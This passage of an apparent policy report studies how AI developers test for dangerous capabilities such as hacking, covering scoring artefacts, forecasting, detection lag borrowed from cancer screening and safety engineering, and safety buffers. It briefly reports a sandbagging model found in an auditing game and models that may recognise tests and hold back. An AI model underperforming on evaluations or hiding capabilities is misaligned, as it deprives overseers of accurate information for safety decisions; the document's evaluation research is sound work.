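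In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Researchers also created sudden jumps on purpose. Small image-reconstruction networks improved gradually when scored by average error, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a chosen threshold.

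Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument, finding that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still flat. They doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, since many occur on classification tasks with no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, because the correct answer earns credit only when it is the model's top choice. They claim that some published examples of sudden gains are artefacts of scoring, but not that language models can never gain an ability suddenly.

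### When only a complete attack counts

For dangerous capabilities, however, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one, because someone who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to make a virus does not have a virus. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many settings that matter for policy, the quantity of interest may be discontinuous. If so, the jump from 11 to 60 per cent is a real and sudden increase in danger, even though nothing sudden happened inside the model.

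Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful to testers because it implies that a finer score can give a warning that an all-or-nothing score can't. A developer can base its verdict on how many tasks the model completes, and its alert threshold on how many steps it completes. But the finer score has to track the harmful outcome. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of wrong tokens was only weakly related to exact matches on a word-unscrambling task, so a forecast of one would be little help in predicting the other.

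Steps also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that language models make most of their errors at a few key tokens and hardly any elsewhere, which is why long outputs are more reliable than the formula for equal steps predicts. But suppose nine of the ten steps succeed 99 per cent of the time and the tenth only 2 per cent. The average accuracy per step is then 89 per cent, so the formula would predict success in 32 per cent of attempts. The true figure is under 2 per cent.

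If a new model solved the tenth step, the average score would barely change, but complete successes would rise from 2 to about 90 per cent. Partial credit gives no useful warning here unless testers score the hard step separately. This is a reason to use the bottleneck tests that the Frontier Model Forum recommends, provided experts can identify the bottleneck in advance.

### Jumps that a finer score doesn't remove

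Some jumps remain even with continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, C-Eval and MMLU, the latter covering 57 subjects. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, or the squared error of the model's probabilities. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern with a probability-based score on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

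Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both views. They trained hundreds of small models of each size on addition, with different random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that largely failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

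They ran a similar experiment on real language models. Retraining these from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models 80 times and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter models split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models all did about as well as guessing or better. The low-scoring group had mostly failed to learn the answer format. This result is less worrying for dangerous skills, since a tester can often fix a formatting problem.

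If the pattern holds for large models, a negative test result for one model doesn't rule out the capability in another of the same size. Suppose that 30 per cent of training runs at a given size would produce a certain hacking skill. A developer's model correctly tests negative, and the developer then trains another of the same size from a new starting point. The new model has a 30 per cent chance of having the skill, without any increase in scale to serve as a warning. Whether large models vary this much between runs is uncertain, because developers usually train their largest model only once and few can afford to repeat the run.

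### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast jumps in capability using models that had not yet made them. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump occur in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it occur in weaker models still. Researchers can therefore observe the jump in small fine-tuned models and estimate where it would occur without fine-tuning.

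They describe performance with a flat line that turns upwards at some level of loss, E:

- performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

A is the slope after the turn and B is the level of guessing. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

- E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted k, α and C to the fine-tuned models, then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a forecast of the loss at which a prompted model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

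They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, which did little better than guessing on four standard tests, and checked the forecasts against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were close to the true turning points. They then discarded the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, it could predict the jump using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. On the other two tests, it needed models trained with about half.

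This is the most promising method here for repeated testing, since a fine-tuned version of today's model could be an early indicator of the next model's capabilities. But a fourfold lead is short compared with the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which covered tasks where models had already begun to succeed. The lead also counts only pretraining, the main training run, and leaves out gains from later training, tools and larger token budgets.

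Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They forecast that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no model of that size trained on the same data exists to test the forecast. They caution that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. Most of the dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity require agents of this kind.

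### How far performance can be forecast

Forecasting has a mixed record even after models have begun to succeed at a task, when it should be easier. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, showed no clear trend, varied too much to interpret, or suddenly improved.

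The experimental set-up also mattered. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The laboratories used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome some of these problems. The experiments used small models on fairly easy tests.

Other results suggest that improvement can be more predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that poor tuning can hide a regular trend. They saw no usable relationship between model size and loss when they tried four or 16 combinations of training settings at each size,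 but they could fit an accurate one with 256, even with models as small as 4 million parameters. They still warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to large models.

They also rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, provided the pretraining data stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites other work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. It adds that researchers had not tried the earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science. Keeping the data fixed is a demanding condition because developers tend to change their data between generations, which is when a dangerous-capability forecast would be most useful.

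Outsiders usually know neither the loss nor the data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead predicted benchmark scores from release dates and public ratings. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. When they tested the method on past data, its typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points.

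The forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026 were 87 per cent for models with well-developed software around them and 54 per cent for models with a simple set-up. The best published result early that year was 80.9 per cent, about six points below the higher forecast. The benchmark's faulty checks may account for part of the error.

That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, but changing the assumptions about elicitation shifted the forecast by 33 points, far more than the error in the trend. One good forecast in programming also doesn't show that the method works for hacking. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 66 per cent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, using much less data from well-equipped runs. They warned that all their forecasts might be too low because they ignored the gains from extra computation per answer.

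### The measured pace

Progress looks smoother when measured by time horizons because they combine results from many tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the length of software task the best models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

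AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates slower growth from METR's data. It found that the 80 per cent time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Claude Mythos Preview included. This doesn't contradict the faster estimate, which uses a different success rate and starting point. AISI also fitted doubling times to its own short hacking tasks.

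| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | about 7 months | 1.8-fold |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1-fold |
| AISI's reading of METR, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.7-fold |
| AISI, hacking, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7-fold |
| AISI, hacking, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold |

These differences matter to a developer deciding how large a safety buffer to leave between two rounds. AISI's estimate for hacking almost halved in three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

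The size of the break is hard to measure because the test had become almost too easy for the models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also relies on experts' estimates, rather than timed attempts, of how long most tasks would take a person. However, the earlier trend did not depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

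Epoch AI notes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This argument concerns how dangerous the models are in practice and doesn't cast doubt on the break from the trend. If anything, similar results from two companies make it less likely that the break was a fluke of one training run.

Performance on individual tasks can change suddenly even while the time horizon doubles steadily. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. A developer whose capability threshold depends on one such task could see that task go from impossible to routine within a few models, while the overall trend looked smooth.

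### A 32-step attack

The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network described earlier, lets testers compare the two ways of scoring on a task close to real harm. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts but never finished. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten attempts, making it the first model to complete the attack. A newer checkpoint finished six of ten.

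Opus 4.6 never completed an attack and its successor did, so the change looks sudden if only complete attacks are counted. It looks more gradual in the average number of steps completed, which rose from 16 to 22. If, as a rough approximation, every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, these averages correspond to success rates of about 95.3 and 97.6 per cent per step. Roughly halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent, would then raise the share of complete attacks from about 22 to 46 per cent.

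Both figures are higher than what AISI saw, perhaps because some steps are much harder than others, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. Opus 4.6 completed no attacks, but a tester who had applied this approximation to its step counts would have expected some already, and would at least not have been surprised by the next model.

Ten attempts per checkpoint also leave a lot of room for chance. The older Mythos checkpoint completed the attack three times and the newer one six times. If both were equally capable, a split of those nine successes at least this uneven would occur about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The doubling is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack. To detect a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent four times out of five, AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

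The newer checkpoint was probably better, because in three of ten attempts it also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier one could not complete.

The same test gives p ≈ 0.21 for Opus 4.6 against the first Mythos checkpoint (zero complete attacks against three), so complete attacks alone don't clearly establish the most widely noticed jump either. Only the difference between Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint (zero against six) is hard to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.01). A tester who compared each model only with the one before it could have dismissed both increases as chance and missed the overall change.

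The simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. An alert defender might end the attack after a single noisy step. The hardest step would then be one that The Last Ones doesn't include, and progress on the 32 steps it does include would give little warning of when a model could complete the missing one.

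## How the time between rounds affects what is caught

Testers see a model's progress only when they run a round. Heron gained its hacking skill in May and the company found out in September, so the detection lag was four months. A less sensitive test in September could have missed the skill and extended the lag to ten months. The average lag depends on the time between rounds and on how sensitive each round is.

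### The average lag

Let rounds take place T months apart, each with sensitivity s, and let a capability appear at a random moment between two of them. On average it waits T/2 for the next round. Every round that misses it adds another T months. If the misses are independent, the average number of misses before the first success is (1 − s)/s, so

- expected detection lag = T/2 + T × (1 − s)/s = T × (1/s − 1/2)

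With rounds every six months and a sensitivity of 0.8, the average lag is 6 × (1.25 − 0.5), or 4.5 months. With rounds every three months and a sensitivity of 0.5, it is 3 × (2 − 0.5), also 4.5 months. A company that doubled its number of rounds by switching to quicker tests would not shorten the average lag if the switch reduced sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.5.

| Time between rounds | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.9 |
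|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 9 months | 7.3 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 3.7 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 2.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |

Halving the interval between rounds always halves the detection lag. Raising the test's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the lag by more than half, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the lag by less than a fifth. A company with a poor test should therefore probably improve it before running it more often.

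The T/2 comes from the inspection of safety equipment, such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, which can fail without anyone noticing until an emergency. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, uses it for a single component. It also warns that the risk of a hidden fault is highest just before each test, so equipment can meet its safety target on average but miss it for part of every interval. Likewise, if a developer keeps updating an AI model, the last test result becomes less reliable as the next round approaches.

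The formula assumes that a defect is equally likely to appear at any moment. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) instead lets the rate at which defects appear change over time. If the rate is rising, more defects appear late in an interval, and the average wait until the next inspection is shorter than T/2. AI capabilities often arrive with a particular training run, so a developer can improve on an evenly spaced schedule by testing after each training run.

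### Catching it while there is time to act

A round meant to give advance warning has to fall after an early sign appears and before the danger arrives, and this timing can matter more to a developer than a short average lag. In cancer screening, this window is called the sojourn time, the period when a test can detect a tumour that has not yet caused symptoms. Engineers call the period between a hidden defect and a breakdown the delay time, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) applied the idea to factories. For an AI model, the window could be the time between crossing the alert threshold and crossing the capability threshold.

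Of the two schedules with a 4.5-month lag, the one with more frequent but less sensitive rounds is more likely to give a warning if the window is short, but less likely if it is long. If the window lasts two months, a six-monthly round has a one in three chance of falling inside it and then an 80 per cent chance of success, so the chance of a warning is 27 per cent. Three-monthly rounds with a sensitivity of 0.5 give a 33 per cent chance. If the window lasts six months, the chance is 80 per cent with six-monthly rounds and 75 per cent with three-monthly rounds.

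An average window can also be misleading. *Estimation of screening test (Hemoccult®) sensitivity in colorectal cancer mass screening* put the average sojourn time for bowel cancer at about two years, but under its model the time was less than one year for 40 per cent of cancers. A yearly test would give no early warning of many of those cancers.

### Misses that repeat

So far, each round has had an independent chance of catching a capable model that earlier rounds missed. But suppose the tests miss 20 per cent of capable models for a reason that persists between rounds, such as software that prevents a model from running its code. Further rounds will miss the same models. If the misses were independent, three rounds would leave only 0.8 per cent of capable models undetected.

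| Rounds | Still missed if all misses are due to chance | Half have a lasting cause | All have a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

In the middle case, the second round helps, but nine in ten of the capable models that remain undetected after it were missed for a lasting reason. A third negative from the same test provides almost no new information about those models.

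Haug and Coupé (2020), in *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, explain that medical researchers distinguish the sensitivity of one test from that of a programme of repeated tests. The programme does better because a later round can find a lesion that an earlier one missed. How much better depends on why the misses happen. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* assumes that misses in yearly tests for blood in the stool are independent, but warns that flat growths in the right side of the bowel may bleed less. The test could miss the same growth every year, and the analysis would then overstate the benefit of repeating the test.

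*Double faecal immunochemical testing in patients with symptoms suspicious of colorectal cancer* gives an idea of the size of this effect. Among 88 patients with bowel cancer who took the same kind of stool test twice, 75 tested positive both times, ten tested positive once, and three tested negative both times. A single test therefore missed about 9 per cent of the cancers. If the two tests had been independent, both would have missed 0.8 per cent, but both missed 3.4 per cent, about four times as many. Three patients are too few for a precise estimate, but double misses were also more common than independence predicts in the larger group of advanced growths, by a factor of about two.

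### What breaks a persistent miss

With safety equipment, a persistent fault ends when engineers take the system out of service and overhaul it. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide faults into those that a routine test can reveal and those that it can't. If the test covers a share c of faults and overhauls happen every O months, their formulas imply

- average hidden time = c × T/2 + (1 − c) × O/2

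In one example, a yearly test covers 80 per cent of faults and an overhaul takes place every ten years. The average fault stays hidden for 1.4 years. The faults the yearly test covers contribute 0.4 years to that average, and the 20 per cent it can't reveal contribute 1.0 year, or 71 per cent of the total.

For AI, the equivalent of an overhaul is a thorough change in how testers look for a capability. With six-monthly rounds, 80 per cent coverage and a new method every two years, the average lag would be 4.8 months. Switching to monthly rounds, still with a new method every two years, would cut it to 2.8 months. Using a new method at every six-monthly round would cut it to 3.0 months, with a sixth as many rounds as monthly testing. This comparison favours changing the method, because it assumes that each new method finds everything the old one missed.

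Still, an imperfect new method can be worth more than another round of the old one. If it found only half of the persistent misses, one round would cut the undetected share from 20 to 10 per cent, which no number of rounds with the old method could do. There are three main ways to change the method.

New tests help when the old task could not reveal the problem. SINTEF describes a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector can pass every time even though dirt blocks the opening where gas would enter in a real leak. A better test would resemble the real emergency more closely. For Heron, that might mean testing on a live network instead of isolated servers.

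New elicitation methods help when the task is sound but testers aren't getting the model's best performance. In the UK institute's auditing game, once testers were allowed to train the models, they found a sandbagger that 160 hours of other work had missed. For a larger-scale example from mammography, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that British researchers found that taking two views of each breast instead of one was associated with 15 to 20 per cent fewer cancers between screens, with no change in the schedule.

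A different evaluator can help by bringing other tools and assumptions, but it can still miss what the previous one missed if it receives the same restricted version of the model or runs the same software with the same token cap.

Changing the method makes scores harder to compare between rounds, unless the developer also runs the new method on saved checkpoints.

### What cancers between screens can show

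An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram and others were not, so interval cancers include both those the test missed and those that grew later. Radiologists try to tell the two apart by re-examining the earlier mammogram.

Houssami and Hunter cite a Spanish review of 1,012 interval cancers. It classed 48 per cent as true interval cancers, which had not been visible at the screen, and 23 per cent as missed. Another 17 per cent had shown only minimal signs, and 11 per cent were occult, or hard to see on a mammogram. The occult cases resemble persistent misses, since more frequent mammograms would probably miss them too. Across the programmes Houssami and Hunter compare, about 20 to 25 per cent of interval cancers had been missed, so better reading of the images could have prevented only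 a minority.

The length of the interval seems to matter as well. Interval cancers made up about 15 per cent of cancers in screened women in one programme that screened every year, 17 to 30 per cent in most programmes that screened every two years, and 32 to 38 per cent in those that screened every three years. The programmes also differed in populations and methods, so the schedule may not explain the whole rise.

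Hindsight affects judgments about whether an earlier round missed something or it emerged later. In a pilot study, radiologists who knew they were looking at interval cancers judged more of them to have been visible than did colleagues who came across the same images in routine work. A similar problem can arise when a company retests an old checkpoint after a surprise, because hints taken from the new model's successful attack might teach the old model the skill instead of revealing that it already had it.

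Researchers can also estimate sensitivity and sojourn time from the number of cancers found at each screen and between screens, without re-examining any images. Day and Walter (1984), in *Simplified models of screening for chronic disease*, did this with data from a New York breast cancer trial. The two are hard to separate because a high detection rate could mean either that the test is good or that cancers stay detectable for a long time. Geurts, Aarts and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening*, compared methods applied to the same data. For one French bowel cancer programme, one method gave a sojourn time of two years and a sensitivity of 75 per cent, while others gave about five years and 50 per cent.

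If every cancer had exactly the stated sojourn time and misses were independent, yearly screening would catch 94 or 97 per cent of cancers before symptoms, depending on which of those estimates is used. Screening every three years would catch 50 or 67 per cent. Data that are insufficient to determine a test's sensitivity may therefore still support frequent testing, while leaving the value of less frequent testing uncertain.

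### Where the comparison fails

A model's capability depends partly on the tools and computation that testers give it, whereas a tumour stays the same however a doctor examines it. The contrast is not quite absolute, because *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* points out that the screening technology defines the "screen-detectable" stage of a cancer. But a better scanner only reveals a tumour, while better software around a model reveals a dangerous skill and also makes that skill available to anyone who copies the software.

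Screening also follows the same people over time, while a developer usually tests a series of new models. The lag formula applies to such a series only if each new model keeps the capability and the test stays equally sensitive to it. Chance misses should become rarer as models improve. Heron's test has about an 18 per cent chance of missing a model that can break into 40 per cent of such servers, but only a 2 per cent chance of missing one that can break into half of them. Sensitivity can also fall, for example if newer models recognise tests more often and hold back.

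Screening programmes learn of missed cancers because these usually cause symptoms eventually. AI developers have no reliable count of missed capabilities to use in a calculation like Day and Walter's, because a missed capability may show no sign until somebody uses it. Developers also test only a handful of models, whereas medical researchers can follow tens of thousands of patients.

The comparison with safety equipment fails because the real event can happen much more often with a public AI model. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator, says that the rate of real emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below one, so that a test finds a fault before an emergency exposes it. A valve might be needed in a fire once in a decade, but attackers can try a public model every day, so no practical schedule of rounds after release would satisfy this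 rule. The most thorough round therefore has to come before release, and later ones can only limit how long a mistake lasts.

Developers have one advantage over doctors. They can go back to a saved checkpoint and run tests that didn't exist when it was made, while an old mammogram is a fixed image.

### How large the safety buffer has to be

While a capability stays hidden, it may also keep growing. If the trend doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between rounds. For a doubling time of four months, which is close to several of the estimates for software and hacking tasks, that is

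- 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 in six months
- 2^(12/4) = 8 in twelve months

The worst case is a model that falls just short of the alert threshold in one round. By the next round six months later, its successor will be 2.8 times as capable. To make sure the successor is still below the capability threshold, the developer has to set the alert at or below about 35 per cent (1/2.8) of that threshold.

| Time between rounds | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
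|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 77% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% | 59% |
| 12 months | 6% | 13% | 35% |

The percentages apply to a measure that grows exponentially, such as a time horizon. If the capability threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, a six-month schedule would need an alert at about 14 hours. The percentages do not apply to a count of servers, because going from 5 to 10 successes out of 30 may take much more or less time than a time horizon takes to double.

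The calculation also assumes that the alert never fails. To allow for a failure in one round, the developer needs a buffer for twelve months of growth, which would put the alert at five hours, but no buffer is large enough if the alert keeps failing round after round.

Testing also takes time. If two months pass between the start of testing and the verdict, the average lag grows by two months, and the gap between the last tested version and the next verdict grows from six months to eight. Growth over eight months is fourfold, so the alert has to drop to 25 per cent of the threshold, or ten hours. Two months isn't unusually slow for a test involving people, since the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks before anyone could analyse the results. The alert has to be lower still if the company needs time to build safeguards after a positive verdict.

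The alert threshold also has to be lowered to allow for measurement error and post-training gains, which can be larger than the growth between rounds. In METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the confidence interval was about 3.5 times the central figure. Dividing ten hours by 3.5 gives a threshold of 2.9 hours. If testers used the UK institute's small token budget while attackers could use the large one, the sevenfold difference in time horizon would lower the threshold to 24 minutes. The best models passed that point long ago, so the alert would always be on and would be useless to the developer. Multiplying the worst cases together probably exaggerates the buffer needed, but it shows why a developer should test with the larger budget instead of allowing for it in the buffer.

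All of this assumes a smooth trend. A successor five times as capable as a model just below the 35 per cent alert would reach 177 per cent of the capability threshold with no earlier warning. Claude Mythos Preview substantially exceeded the earlier trend in hacking, so the average pace is not a safe upper limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. All twelve companies whose policies it assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so a developer could not set an alert at 35 per cent of them.

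### What frequent rounds cost

Maintenance engineers choose an interval by weighing the cost of inspections against the cost of faults that nobody has noticed. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) does this by finding the interval with the lowest total cost per unit of time. A simple version for AI uses C for the cost of a round, λ for the number of dangerous capabilities that appear per month, and h for the expected harm per month while one stays hidden:

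- cost per month = C/T + λ × h × T × (1/s − 1/2)
- best interval = √(C / (λ × h × (1/s − 1/2)))

Suppose, using invented figures, that a round costs $500,000, one dangerous capability appears every two years, and each month that a capability stays hidden causes $1 million of expected harm. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the best interval is four months. If the harm were 100 times as large, the best interval would be a tenth as long, about 12 days. Nobody knows the monthly harm, h, to within a factor of 100, so the formula isn't enough to set a schedule. It does show that, at the same price per round, a less sensitive test should be run more often. In the models in *The Impact of Model Assumptions on Personalized Lung Cancer Screening Recommendations*, assuming a more sensitive test likewise favours longer intervals.

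Testers can save money by running a cheap, partial test often and a full one rarely. Operators of shutdown valves run a partial test by moving a valve about 15 per cent of the way, which shows whether it is stuck without stopping the plant. If monthly automated tests could find 60 per cent of dangerous capabilities, and a perfect full round every six months found the rest, the average lag before a capability is found would be 1.5 months, compared with 3 months for the full rounds alone.

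Rausand and Lundteigen note that operators may instead use partial tests to postpone the full ones and keep the same average. In this example, the company could run full rounds only every 13.5 months and still report an average lag of three months. The 40 per cent of capabilities that only a full round can find would then go undetected for nearly seven months on average, and these might well be the most serious ones.

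### False alarms accumulate

Each extra round is also another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model has a probability f of testing positive in each round, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n rounds is

- 1 − (1 − f)^n

The any-positive rule for three tests had a false alarm rate of 27.1 per cent. If the company used this rule, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 47 per cent with two rounds of testing and 98 per cent with twelve. Under the majority rule, which had a false alarm rate of 2.8 per cent, the chance would be about 6 per cent with two rounds and 29 per cent with twelve.

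Haug and Coupé modelled the same problem for bowel cancer screening from age 50 to 74, using a test with a 2 per cent false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 people, 26,260 would have at least one false alarm with yearly tests, 15,102 with tests every two years and 10,819 with tests every three years. The figures for yearly and two-yearly tests fell by about 40 per cent when the model assumed that people with an earlier correct negative were less likely to get a false alarm later. False alarms on AI tests may also repeat for a lasting reason, such as leaked answers in the training data. These false alarms accumulate more slowly because the same models keep setting them off, and the developer can stop them by fixing the test.

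The cost of a round should include the expected cost of false alarms. If 5 per cent of rounds wrongly delayed a release, at $10 million per delay, that would add an average of $500,000 to the cost of each round in the invented example and lengthen the best interval from four months to 5.7. SINTEF adds that an unnecessary shutdown is dangerous because restarting a plant is hazardous. In AI, false alarms might cause harm by denying defenders a useful tool or by teaching staff to ignore alarms.

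A developer that tests more often can use some of the extra rounds to check alarms. Suppose it tests monthly, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and acts only after two positives in a row. The average lag is 2.3 months, and the chance of acting on a false alarm during a year is about 2.6 per cent. If it uses the same test every six months and acts on a single positive, the lag is 4.5 months and the chance is nearly 10 per cent. The monthly schedule is better on both measures, but it needs six times as many rounds, and its advantage depends on errors being independent from one month to the next.

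## A mathematical model of detection as capabilities rise

The lag formula treats a capability as either present or absent and assumes every round is equally sensitive. In practice a capability usually grows by degrees, and testers may be good at detecting its early stages but poor at detecting later ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the probability that a set of tests reveals how dangerous an AI system has become, depending on which levels of danger the tests cover well.

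### Danger on a single scale

Bova and colleagues measure danger with a single number, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. They don't specify what the levels mean, but in hacking, level 3 might mean breaking into a weak server with hints, and level 8 taking over a well-defended network. The true level at time t is y_t, which nobody observes directly. Testers estimate it with a suite of tests, ordered by the severity of the danger each can reveal. Their estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test comes out positive.

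A test for a level above the true one always comes out negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. This is the any-positive rule again, but it gives a level instead of a yes or no.

The test sensitivity rate, r(y), describes how well the suite detects danger around level y. It is a rate per unit of the scale, so it can be greater than one. If the rate is 2 throughout a unit and the AI system has reached the top of it, at least one test in that unit comes out positive 86 per cent of the time (1 − e⁻²). At a rate of 0.5, this falls to 39 per cent.

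### Deriving the distribution

Let F(y) be the probability that the estimate is no higher than y, and f(y) its density. For the estimate to land exactly at y, a test at y must come out positive and every test above it must come out negative. The first happens at rate r(y) and the second has probability F(y), so

- f(y) = r(y) × F(y)

This step assumes that failing the harder tests doesn't make success at y any less likely. Since f is the derivative of F, dividing both sides by F gives

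- d/dy ln F(y) = r(y)

The next step is to integrate from y up to the true level y_t. The estimate can't exceed y_t, so F(y_t) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. That leaves −ln F(y) equal to the integral of r, or

- F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

The formula is a continuous version of multiplying miss rates. Suppose ten independent tests between levels 5 and 6 each have a 5 per cent chance of a positive result. The probability that all ten miss is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent. With a rate of 0.5 over the same unit, the formula gives e^(−0.5), or 60.7 per cent.

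Three measures of a suite's quality follow from F:

- bias = (average estimate) − y_t
- probability of missing a threshold y\* = F(y\*)
- lag = how far the true level has risen above y\* when the estimate first passes it, averaged over the cases in which it does

Bova and colleagues call the bias positive, but under their formula it is zero or negative, because the estimate never exceeds the true level. This error affects only the sign. With a constant rate k, the average estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level, which is half a unit when k is 2 and two units when k is 0.5.

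The lag is in units of AI progress, so converting it to months requires knowing how fast danger is rising. A lag of 1.5 units is six months if a unit takes four months, but three months if a unit takes two. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers also set safety buffers either in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The equations assume that testers run each test as soon as an AI system could pass it, so any wait for the next scheduled round adds to the lag.

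### A threshold at level 5

In the main example from Bova and colleagues, the capability threshold is at level 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step until it reaches 10. They report an average lag of 0.5 for a stronger test suite and 1.5 for a weaker one, and a miss probability just under 0.1 for the weaker suite. These figures fit rates of 2 for the stronger suite and 0.5 for the weaker one. In their variations, the rate falls to 0.1 over part of the scale. The table shows what the formulas give at these rates.

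| Where testing is good | Missed, stronger suite | Lag, stronger suite | Missed, weaker suite | Lag, weaker suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at every level | 0.005% | 0.50 | 8% | 1.55 |
| only up to level 6 | 9% | 0.47 | 41% | 1.27 |
| only above level 6 | 0.03% | 1.40 | 12% | 2.17 |
| only up to level 6, threshold at 8 | 82% | 0.97 | 82% | 0.97 |

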